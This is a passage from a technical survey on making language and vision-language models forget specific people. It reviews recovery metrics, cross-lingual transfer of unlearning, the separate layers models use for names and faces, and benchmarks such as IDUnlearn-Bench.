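$$A=1\quad\text{or}\quad K\geq 0.15\quad\text{or}\quad M\geq 0.02,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains the person's name or an alias, $K$ is the share of keywords about the person that appear in it, and $M$ is the average probability of words associated with the person over the first eight tokens. A refusal that repeats the name would count as recovery. ERUF's training penalises the name even within refusals, so the test favours ERUF.

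The threshold for $M$ may also exaggerate the difference. ERUF averages 0.014, just below the threshold, while the other four methods average between 0.029 and 0.041. A name or alias appeared in 9.57 percent of ReGLU's responses and 9.54 percent of ERUF's, yet ReGLU's recovery rate was 72.12 percent. Nearly all of the gap between the two methods' recovery rates must come from keywords and probabilities.

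The comparison methods were weak as well. SimNPO, ReGLU and LUNAR all had higher recovery rates than the original model.

For the four singers in both datasets, results were weaker on RWKU's questions, which Mahmood and colleagues did not write. The average score fell from 0.742 to 0.362 on plain questions and from 0.539 to 0.281 under attack, but only from 0.788 to 0.601 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 0.9 to 0.8. A model that has mainly learned to avoid her name could fail to identify her from descriptions and clues, where the name is the answer, and still complete sentences about her.

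### Working out a fact from others

A model that has lost a fact in both directions may still infer it from other facts. In an example from Wang, Niu and their co-authors, a model loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. Their method finds chains of facts that imply the target fact, then removes a small set of facts, enough to break every chain it found.

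They tested this on Harry Potter facts in Qwen3.5 27B. Using NPO on the target facts alone gave a score of 0.794 out of 1 for breaking the chains. Removing the selected supporting facts as well raised the score to 0.926, but the share of nearby facts on which the model gave its original answer fell from 88.9 to 77.7 percent. The score measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them unprompted.

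Many of the facts that could identify a real person are about someone else. To use a fictional example, removing everything a model retrieves at "Ron Weasley" would leave what it retrieves at "Arthur Weasley", including the names of his children. To prevent the inference, an engineer would also have to remove knowledge about related people, which a clean method is supposed to preserve.

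## Whether forgetting a person carries over to other languages

Barack Obama's name in Russian, "Барак Обама", shares no tokens with the English spelling. If a model maps both names to the same internal representation of him, removing that representation should make the model forget him in both languages. Output-level unlearning lacks this advantage in principle, because it trains on answers in particular languages.

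The hypothesis depends on where in the model the two names converge. An edit in a layer where they still have different vectors might affect only one of them, and an edit in the last layers might affect only the language of the answer. The names may also need to converge before the early MLP layers look up facts, because otherwise the model could look up the same facts separately for each name.

### Where languages converge

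Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, summarise earlier research that divides a multilingual model into three stages. The first layers process the input language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and the last layers produce words in the output language.

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) searched the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for those shared across languages. They measured how similar the activations are for the same content in different languages, and how strongly activations cluster by language. Layers 8 to 23 had above-average similarity and little clustering, though these boundaries depend on a constant that they set separately for each model.

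Much of the lookup of facts about people may happen before the languages converge at layer 8. Guo and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3 8B looks up athletes' sports in layers 2 to 8. However, the similarity measure is not specific to names, which might converge earlier.

Entity cells provide some evidence that forgetting a person carries over to other languages. Yona and colleagues repeated their search for the most consistent neuron with "Paris" written in several languages. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the search found the same layer 1 neuron for the different forms. The chat version gave a similar result, and Qwen3 8B gave a noisier one. However, they published no multilingual example for a person, and they did not test whether reversing the neuron makes the model forget Paris in every language.

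### Teaching, unlearning and asking in different languages

Xiang and colleagues tested how far output-level unlearning carries over to other languages by translating TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares a script and a language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B about TOFU's 200 invented authors, made each model unlearn two of them, and then asked about those two in all five languages. Their main method, a form of refusal training, taught the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

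They scored the meaning of each answer, using a second model to estimate whether the answer $x$ and the reference $y$ imply each other:

$$S=\frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,(1-P_C)(1-P_N).$$

Here $P_E$ is the probability that the first text implies the second, $P_C$ that the two contradict each other, and $P_N$ that neither holds. A refusal therefore scores close to zero.

This table shows results for Qwen taught and questioned in the same language. The last five columns give the change in score, in points, after unlearning in each language.

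| Taught and asked in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well every time in the language the model was taught in, but it carried over unevenly to other languages. After unlearning in English, the score of the model taught in German fell 41 points but was still 49, and the score of the model taught in Chinese did not change.

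The Turkish result is the most surprising. That model scored only 11 on English questions about the forgotten authors, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score for them by 55 points. Its Turkish score for the other authors dropped by only 2 points, so general damage doesn't explain the fall. Unlearning in English must have affected something that the model also uses to answer in Turkish.

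Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over best between languages that share a script or family, and from languages that are common in the pretraining data. They count both English and Chinese as strong sources, but the table supports this only for English, because unlearning in Chinese had the smallest effect on the models taught in English and German. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), which tested another model in ten languages, found that similarity in syntax best predicted how well unlearning carried over.

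### The floor effect

Many of the other combinations are hard to interpret because the model could barely answer in the second language even before unlearning. After learning about the authors in English, Qwen scored only 15 on Russian questions. Unlearning in German lowered that score by 5 points, a third of its value, and the English score by 17 points, less than a fifth of its value. A low score after unlearning may therefore be weak evidence that unlearning worked.

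A model can also score low on questions about a fact it knows. The model taught in English scored 11 on German questions, but telling it to answer them in English raised the score by 61 points. It could understand the question and find the fact, but usually couldn't state it in German. An auditor who accepted only German answers would miss most of what the model knew.

Teaching the model in all five languages avoids the floor effect and is closer to the case of someone famous in many countries. This table shows the scores for the forgotten authors:

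| Asked in | Qwen: before | Qwen: unlearned in English | Qwen: unlearned in English, Chinese and Russian | Gemma: before | Gemma: unlearned in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 7 | 1 | 92 | 0 |
| Chinese | 100 | 92 | 1 | 90 | 79 |
| German | 95 | 50 | 11 | 97 | 27 |
| Russian | 97 | 78 | 0 | 97 | 58 |
| Turkish | 92 | 43 | 17 | 82 | 6 |

Unlearning in English alone looks almost perfect when tested in English, but both models could still answer most of the Chinese questions. Unlearning in three languages also removed most of the knowledge in the other two. The Gemma results come from a single run, while those for Qwen are averages over five choices of authors.

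### The language a model learned from

Earlier studies also found that unlearning in English is not enough. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, showed that it hardly reduced what the model BLOOM had memorised in other languages. Their own method picks a random language for each passage during unlearning. It also adjusts the retain loss to how well the original model knows the language:

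$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the original model's confidence in the text. When confidence is high, training mostly copies the original model's predictions. When it is low, training relies more on the text itself. On 32 general facts, this lowered accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM from 50.0 to 19.8 percent in English, and from 24.4 to 6.3 percent on average in five other widely used languages.

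Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, found that how well unlearning carries over to other languages depends on the language in which the model learned the information. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on false news stories in one of nine languages, then had them unlearn the stories by combining gradient ascent on those stories with ordinary training on true ones. When a model had learned the false stories in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of its false answers, whatever the language of the question. When it had learned them in another language, unlearning in English removed 90 percent of the false answers to English questions, but only 55 percent of those to questions in the original language. Unlearning in both languages removed nearly all the false answers in every language.

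An engineer may not know which languages supplied a model's facts about a real person. Unlearning in many languages is not necessarily a safe solution. When Lu and Koehn unlearned the stories in 20 languages that they had not used for teaching, false answers rose by 30 percent in English and by 117 percent in less widely used languages. By contrast, when Xiang and colleagues used Chinese, German and Russian to unlearn facts from the Qwen model they had taught in five languages, its English score fell from 95 to 11, possibly because the model had learned the facts in all three of those languages.

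Differences in scoring make such comparisons harder. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* that unlearned models often mix languages in their answers. A score based on the wording of a reference answer can then miss a correct answer, which makes unlearning look more successful than it was. In Xiang and colleagues' checks, a word-overlap score matched human judgments on only 62 to 68 percent of answers, compared with 89 percent for their meaning-based score.

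### Where output-level unlearning acts

Xiang and colleagues also compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. At the last token of the question, the activations hardly changed in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, though they shifted somewhat more in Chinese. They diverged sharply only in the later layers. Translations of the same question remained about as similar to each other as before in the early and middle layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that this training leaves the space shared across languages largely intact and mainly suppresses answers in the later layers.

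However, the measurements do not show what happened at the author's name. If unlearning had stopped the early layers from adding facts there, the vectors at the last token could show much the same late change, because attention heads carry information from the name to the end of the question mostly in upper layers. A plot of the vectors for Chinese questions along their two main directions of variation also complicates the claim that the earlier layers stay intact, since the vectors from before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10.

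A single correction to the activations provides better evidence of suppression, because it restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. The correction contained none of the forgotten facts, so the models must still have had them. It came from English text but also restored answers in the other languages, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed answers in a similar way across languages. Random corrections of the same size had much weaker effects. The two percentages are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the correction on the forgotten questions themselves.

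### Changing the shared layers

Li and colleagues directly tested whether removal carries over to other languages when it targets the shared layers. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the answers to questions on chemistry, history and law in seven languages. They then used RMU to remove the chemistry answers, training on English, Spanish and Portuguese and changing one layer at a time. This table gives average accuracy in German, French, Hindi and Italian, the four languages they left out of unlearning.

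| Layer changed | Chemistry (forget) | History and law (retain) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% |

Changing layer 9 or 16, both in the shared region, removed the chemistry answers in all four languages and preserved most of the rest. Changing layer 2 destroyed nearly everything in those languages, and changing layer 30 had almost no effect.

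This is good evidence that location matters for RMU, but it doesn't show that an activation-based loss is necessary. Li and colleagues also applied SimNPO, an output-level method, to layer 9 alone. Averaged over all seven languages, accuracy fell to zero on chemistry but only from 59.1 to 58.6 percent on history and law. SimNPO also did well in an early layer, with accuracy of 0.7 percent on chemistry and 55.3 percent on history and law, so the damage from changing early layers seems to depend on the method.

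The chemistry knowledge may also still be in the model. Llama scored 12 percent on the English chemistry questions before the researchers taught it the answers, but only 2 percent after RMU on layer 9. Since it did worse than before it learned the answers, it may have lost the ability to respond properly. Li and colleagues argue that the knowledge is gone because vocabulary projection no longer finds the answers in the middle layers, but projection can miss facts that later layers can still use.

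In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested their method UNLEARN, which finds a small set of directions in the shared weights that encode the facts to be forgotten, separates them from directions needed for other knowledge, and removes them. On a translated version of TOFU, they used it in English to remove 20 authors from Llama 3. The forget-quality score for Spanish questions was 0.197, above their threshold of 0.1, while NPO scored about $6\times10^{-14}$. But NPO also reduced the model's general usefulness in Spanish from 0.59 to 0.09. A badly damaged model can also fail the forget-quality test, so NPO's low score does not prove that the facts survived.

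The writing system affected results even for UNLEARN. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.04 on Hindi questions in their usual script, but 0.174 when the same questions were in Latin letters. This fits the idea that some of what a model stores about a person depends on the script.

Lizzo and Heck then separated the directions that all the languages shared from those specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the authors in every language with little loss of usefulness, while removing one language's own directions mainly affected that language. This supports the idea that the languages share knowledge of the authors. However, finding the shared directions required text in all the languages, so the experiment doesn't show that an engineer could find them from English alone.

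Neither experiment edited the representation of a real person. ERUF started from directions computed for real musicians, but its permanent step was output-level training. Other languages were among its weakest cases. A more direct test would edit the lookup layers using only a person's English name, then ask about that person in other languages. It would need to include languages written in other scripts, and to check first that the original model could answer in each language.

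## Forgetting a person in models that see images

A model that accepts images may recognise Barack Obama in a photograph and answer questions about him without being given his name. An edit to how the model processes his written name would stop those answers only if his face produces the same representation, or if the model at least uses the same weights to look up facts about him.

### From a face to a fact

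A vision-language model adds two parts to a language model $L$. An image encoder $V$ turns a picture into a set of vectors, and a projector $W$ converts these into the kind of vector that $L$ receives for words. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, describe the process as

$$\text{answer}=L\big(W(V(\text{image})),\ \text{question}\big).$$

The language model treats the converted vectors as extra tokens, so its layers can add facts at these image tokens, much as they do at the last token of a name.

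The encoder may recognise some people by itself. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons for famous people in CLIP, a vision system from OpenAI. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes one neuron that responded to pictures of spiders, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The company compared it with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. But CLIP's neuron responded to the word as part of a picture, so it doesn't show that a face and a typed name activate the same representation inside a language model.

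After a model recognises someone in an image, it must still recall facts about them. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models recall less about an entity from its image than from its name, and *Too Late to Recall* offers an explanation. It tested 14 models, using only images whose subject the model had named correctly, and 11 were less accurate with images than with names. For LLaVA-MORE 8B, accuracy was 41 percent when the underlying language model was given the name and 23 percent when the full model was given the image.

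In LLaVA models, probes could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle or late layers, after the early MLP layers that normally look up facts. Copying the outputs of those early layers from the text-only model closed 35 percent of the gap in factual recall between images and names, while copying them to random positions closed 16 percent. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B identified the object early and recalled facts about as well from images as from names. The gap can also be small in newer models. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B answered 6 percent of one set of questions and 11 percent of another from a photograph, compared with 8 and 14 percent when the question named the subject.

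Editing the early lookup layers to remove a person might affect both the face and the name in a model that recognises faces early, but the face may bypass the edit in a model that recognises faces late.

### Separate layers for names and faces

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for the relevant layers among the 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They first fine-tuned the model on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people, each with a portrait and a set of facts. They then used causal tracing, but replaced the person's name or photograph with someone else's instead of adding noise.

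Restoring the original MLP outputs helped most at the name's tokens in layers 0 to 5 for names, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for faces. Attention mattered most at the final token in the middle and late layers, which fits the role of extraction heads. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

The two groups of layers don't overlap, so editing one could leave the other route to the facts intact. However, fine-tuning the model to link particular faces with facts may have created one of these routes. *Too Late to Recall* traced LLaVA-1.5 7B without first teaching it about new people and found strong effects only at the end of the prompt, not at the image tokens.

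Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, provide some evidence from people whom models learned about in ordinary training. They gave models a false statement about a celebrity, then asked a question that identified the celebrity by name or by photograph. On questions about occupation, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave its stored answer instead of the false one 26 percent of the time with a name and 61 percent with a photograph. Switching off early-to-middle MLP layers at the image tokens made the three models they examined rely more on the false statement, so those layers seem to supply stored facts about real people too. A prompt that tells a model to treat someone as unknown might also work less well when the user supplies a photograph, though Paraselli and colleagues did not test this.

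### Moving the facts into another model

Causal tracing shows which layers the model uses, but those layers might only pass on information that other weights supply. To test this, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned LLaVA into the original one, which had never learned about the invented people. If $S$ is the log-probability of the whole correct answer, the gain from copying one type of component $m$ in layers 0 to $N$ is

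$$\Delta(m,N)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[S_{\text{with copied weights}}-S_{\text{original}}\big].$$

Copying only the MLP weights produced 79 percent of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so their contributions must overlap. The MLP gain grew fastest as layers 8 to 15 were added, which roughly matches the layers that tracing found for faces.

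This is better evidence of storage than tracing alone, because the copied weights gave the model answers it didn't have before. But it only shows where fine-tuning put these facts, and pretraining may store facts about a real person elsewhere.

### Overlap with visual skills

An edit that removes a face could also stop the model from describing what it sees. Ko and colleagues estimated this risk with two kinds of question about the same photograph. One kind needs stored facts, such as where the person lives, and the other needs only the picture, such as the colour of the person's hair. For each weight $\theta_j$, they calculated how sensitive the answers are to a small change:

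$$F_j=\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial S/\partial\theta_j)^2\big].$$

They did this separately for each kind of question, then calculated the Fisher overlap, which is the cosine similarity between the two lists of values in each part of the model. Suppose a part has two weights, with sensitivities of (9, 1) for stored facts and (1, 9) for visual questions. The overlap is $18/82\approx0.22$, so an engineer could change the first weight with little effect on vision. If the visual sensitivities were (8, 2), the overlap would be about 0.99.

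The image encoder and projector had the highest overlap, attention layers had less, and the language model's MLP layers had the least. The MLP layers are therefore the safest of these to edit, at least for preserving visual skills. The measure doesn't compare one person's facts with another's, so low overlap doesn't mean that an edit will leave facts about other people intact.

A high overlap doesn't rule out editing the encoder either. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) edit the image encoder but limit how much the weights that matter for other abilities can change. They report competitive forgetting with little harm to visual perception. They also found that, in the model's hidden states, questions about identity cluster by person, while questions about appearance cluster by type of question.

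### PAVA

PAVA, the removal method in *Where Identity Lives*, trains only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects for faces. It uses a quarter of the language model's layers, which in Qwen2.5-VL 7B are layers 7 to 13. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid\text{image},q)\big].$$

The first term applies NPO to questions about the person's facts. In the second, $q$ is a question about something visible in the same photograph, such as clothing or the background, and $a$ is the answer the model gave before unlearning. This term preserves the model's ability to describe the picture without requiring data about other people. The constant $\lambda$ is 3.

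The table shows the share of answers that contain a correct fact after each method removes 5 percent of the invented people. Every question comes with a photograph. Gradient difference, KL minimisation and MANU also use data about the people to be retained. KL minimisation keeps predictions on this data close to the original ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL: forgotten | Qwen2.5-VL: retained | LLaVA-1.5: forgotten | LLaVA-1.5: retained |
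|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.0 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| Gradient difference | 54.0 | 87.9 | 44.0 | 66.5 |
| KL minimisation | 72.0 | 83.7 | 52.0 | 67.6 |
| MANU | 46.0 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0 | 61.2 | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| NPO | 60.0 | 73.5 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| PAVA | 36.0 | 74.9 | 46.0 | 63.5 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA removes the most and does less damage than the other methods that use only the forget set. After PAVA, the model still gives the right type of answer 98 percent of the time, such as a city when asked where someone lives, so it hasn't just stopped working. On LLaVA-1.5, gradient difference removes slightly more than PAVA and does slightly less damage.

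Part of PAVA's advantage comes from which layers it trains. Restricting NPO to the chosen layers of Qwen2.5-VL lowered the forgotten score from 60 to 50 and raised the retained score from 73.5 to 76.8. Adding the questions about appearance then lowered the forgotten score to 36. Training attention layers instead left the forgotten score at 74, and training the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers reduced both scores to 0.7. Tracing was therefore a useful guide to which layers to train, although Hase's team found it a poor guide to where to replace a fact. Weaker training of the random layers might have avoided the collapse in scores, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the chosen layers.

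PAVA targets the layers where the model processes faces in general, not layers specific to the person being removed. When Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing with four other groups of 25 people, three groups gave the same seven layers and the fourth differed by one. Only the training questions determine whom the model forgets.

In a relearning test, each model was retrained on 10 to 30 percent of the forgotten people and then asked about the others. Scores on the others rose by an average of 2.3 points for PAVA, 8.7 for NPO and 19.7 for gradient ascent. PAVA's result is strong because it had also removed more than either of the other methods, so its model had more to regain.

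PAVA worked less well in other settings. When it was used to remove 10 percent of the people from Qwen2.5-VL, the score on forgotten people fell only from 89 to 73. On Qwen3-VL 8B, that score fell from 80 to 62. Gradient difference reached the same score with less damage to retained people, scoring 84.2 on them against PAVA's 75.1. Each result comes from a single run.

The main results also don't show whether the model forgot the same people when asked by name. In a separate experiment on LLaVA-1.5, Ko and colleagues edited the layers for names, then those for faces. The score on photographs of forgotten people fell from 72 to 38, while correct answers to named questions about retained people fell only from 36 to 34. Applying NPO to the whole language model in both rounds lowered these scores to 64 and 18. Editing the two sets of layers separately worked better, but two edits would not have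 been needed if names and faces shared a single representation.

### Pruning neurons and masking weights

MANU, the neuron-pruning method described earlier, combines four measures of a neuron's importance. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define one of them as

$$I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{|\bar z_{\text{image}}-\bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{image}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon},$$

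where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average activity on questions with an image or with text alone. A neuron with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, while one with averages of 5 and 5 scores zero.

This is an odd choice for removing a whole person. A neuron that responds equally to someone's face and name would be an ideal target, but it scores zero on this measure. Two of the other three measures also depend on differences between images and text, one in how often the neuron is active and the other in how strongly. The fourth measures how much the activity varies.

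Liu and colleagues pruned 2 percent of the neurons they ranked in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The model's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 38.4 percent on the people it was meant to forget, and from 46.7 to 44.9 percent on the people it was meant to remember. Pruning 10 percent lowered the two scores to 34.8 and 34.2 percent, so most of the additional loss in accuracy was on the people it was meant to remember.

MMUnlearner chooses individual weights instead of neurons. It calculates the same squared gradients as the Fisher overlap and allows gradient ascent to change a weight only if

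$$\frac{F_j(\text{forget})}{F_j(\text{preserve})}\geq 1.$$

A weight with a sensitivity of 4 for the forget set and 2 for the data to preserve could be changed, but one with sensitivities of 4 and 8 could not.

Huo and colleagues designed MMUnlearner to remove only the link between a face and a person. The data to preserve includes text questions about the same person, so the model should still answer when someone types the name. This is a reasonable goal for preventing facial recognition, but it is different from forgetting the person. On MLLMU-Bench, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions about the targeted people fell from 45.8 to 31.2 percent for image questions and from 38.4 to 34.2 percent for text questions.

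The two papers report conflicting results on how ordinary unlearning on images affects text. Liu and colleagues found that gradient ascent removed more knowledge when the model was tested with image questions than with text questions. Huo and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and benchmark. Gradient ascent on image questions alone lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on image questions and 5.9 points on text questions. They also trained the image encoder, and such choices may determine where the forgetting appears.

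### A test for forgetting the whole person

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tests whether these methods remove more than the answers they train on. Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench around 60 invented people, with about 24 images each, including faces, fingerprints and personal documents. They taught the models direct facts, such as a person's ID number, then tested them with 4,860 other prompts, or probes, in four families:

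- Attribute access asks for a fact about someone, given their name, face or fingerprint.
- Identity access asks who someone is, given a fact, a document or an image.
- Identity binding asks whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person.
- Identity reconstruction combines clues such as relationships and attributes, for example to identify someone's friend.

This table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL 4B after each method was used to try to remove five people. It omits identity binding, which needs separate treatment.

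| Model | Forgotten: attribute access | Forgotten: identity access | Forgotten: reconstruction | Retained: attribute access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about them | 10.48 | 20.91 | 24.44 | 9.52 |
| After learning about them | 98.57 | 70.00 | 71.11 | 100.00 |
| NPO | 97.14 | 70.00 | 68.89 | 99.96 |
| Gradient difference | 80.00 | 68.18 | 77.78 | 88.66 |
| MMUnlearner, language weights | 44.76 | 49.09 | 75.56 | 93.68 |
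| MMUnlearner, vision weights | 50.48 | 55.45 | 48.89 | 89.78 |
| R2MU | 12.38 | 20.91 | 24.44 | 9.09 |

MMUnlearner with language weights more than halves direct recall and largely preserves performance on retained people, but it doesn't reduce reconstruction. Reconstruction accuracy rises from 71.11 to 75.56 percent, which means little because it is only two more correct answers out of 45 questions about five people.

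Some of these answers may come from facts the model was supposed to keep, since a retained person's profile could reveal a friendship with a forgotten person.

Reconstruction doesn't always survive unlearning. In Qwen3-VL 8B, MMUnlearner with language weights lowered the reconstruction score from 71.11 to 33.33 percent, close to the 28.89 percent the model scored before it learned about these people. But the same edit lowered direct recall of people the model was meant to remember from 100 to 64.03 percent. The 4B model's result may therefore reflect weaker unlearning more than a special difficulty in preventing reconstruction from clues.

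R2MU, which redirects a model's internal representations of its reasoning, was meant to remove only some of the 60 people, but it returned the scores for all of them almost to where they were before learning. This may be a poor test of representation-level unlearning, because Sun and colleagues had to convert the image questions into text to use R2MU.

The label "vision weights" is also doubtful. A third of the attribute questions contain no image, so changing only the image encoder could not affect them. If the 8B model still answered those questions, its overall attribute score would stay at about 32 percent or higher. With MMUnlearner's vision version it fell to 19.52 percent, so something outside the encoder must also have changed. Comparisons between the language and vision versions are therefore weak evidence about where a person is represented.

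### Faces, fingerprints and reverse questions

Sun and colleagues also compared names, faces, and fingerprints as ways to prompt a model for the same facts. After MMUnlearner changed the language weights of Qwen3-VL 2B, names recovered 25 percent of the facts the model had previously known, faces recovered 55 percent, and fingerprints recovered 41 percent. At least one of the three worked for 71 percent of the facts, so an audit that used only names would have missed most of what the model could still reveal.

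This suggests that the routes are partly separate, but the training may have caused this separation. The researchers taught the models facts from names, faces and fingerprints in separate examples, so a model could learn three sets of associations without forming a single representation of the person. A model might form a more unified representation of someone who appears in many captioned photographs.

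Results also differed between forward and reverse questions, so neither direction can serve as a test for both. For facts that the taught model could use in both directions, MMUnlearner with language weights left Qwen3-VL 4B able to get from the person to the fact in 40 percent of cases and from the fact to the person in all of them. In the 8B model, the figures were 4 and 60 percent. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they were 20 percent and zero.

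Facts that many people share were the hardest to remove. Averaged over 15 runs of MMUnlearner, the models still gave the right gender 100 percent of the time, the right medication 98.67 percent of the time, and the right ID number 30.67 percent of the time. But 41 of the 60 people take no medication, so a model could often answer correctly without remembering the person.

### Why the binding score needs care

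Every binding question pairs two pieces of evidence from the same person, so the correct answer is always yes, and a model that answers yes to everything scores 100 percent. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to all 480 questions before it had learned about any of these people, and Sun and colleagues exclude it from their conclusions about binding.

The researchers still argue that unlearning can make it easier to link evidence about someone. In Qwen3-VL 2B, MMUnlearner with language weights lowered direct recall but raised the binding score from 42.5 to 92.5 percent for forgotten people and from 34.09 to 73.64 percent for retained people. A general tendency to say yes would explain both increases. In the 8B model, the score rose from 65 to 77.5 percent for forgotten people and fell for retained ones, which fits the researchers' account better. But the five forgotten people have only 40 binding questions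 between them, so the rise in the 8B model comes from five answers. Adding pairs from different people would show whether a model can still recognise a match or has become more likely to say yes.

### People the model already knew

Most of this evidence concerns invented people whom researchers had recently taught to a model by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues found such faces easier to remove than real ones the model already knew. Ko and colleagues warn that the layers they found may be less distinct for someone a model has learned about from many sources on the web. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested removal methods on ten celebrities the model already recognised, and found that many methods hide knowledge instead of fully removing it.

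The way researchers teach a model about invented people also affects which parts of the model store that information. Sun and colleagues kept the image encoder and projector fixed during training, so only the language model could learn to link the invented faces with facts. For a celebrity, the encoder may already have neurons specific to that person's face, as in CLIP. Editing only the language model would leave those neurons unchanged.
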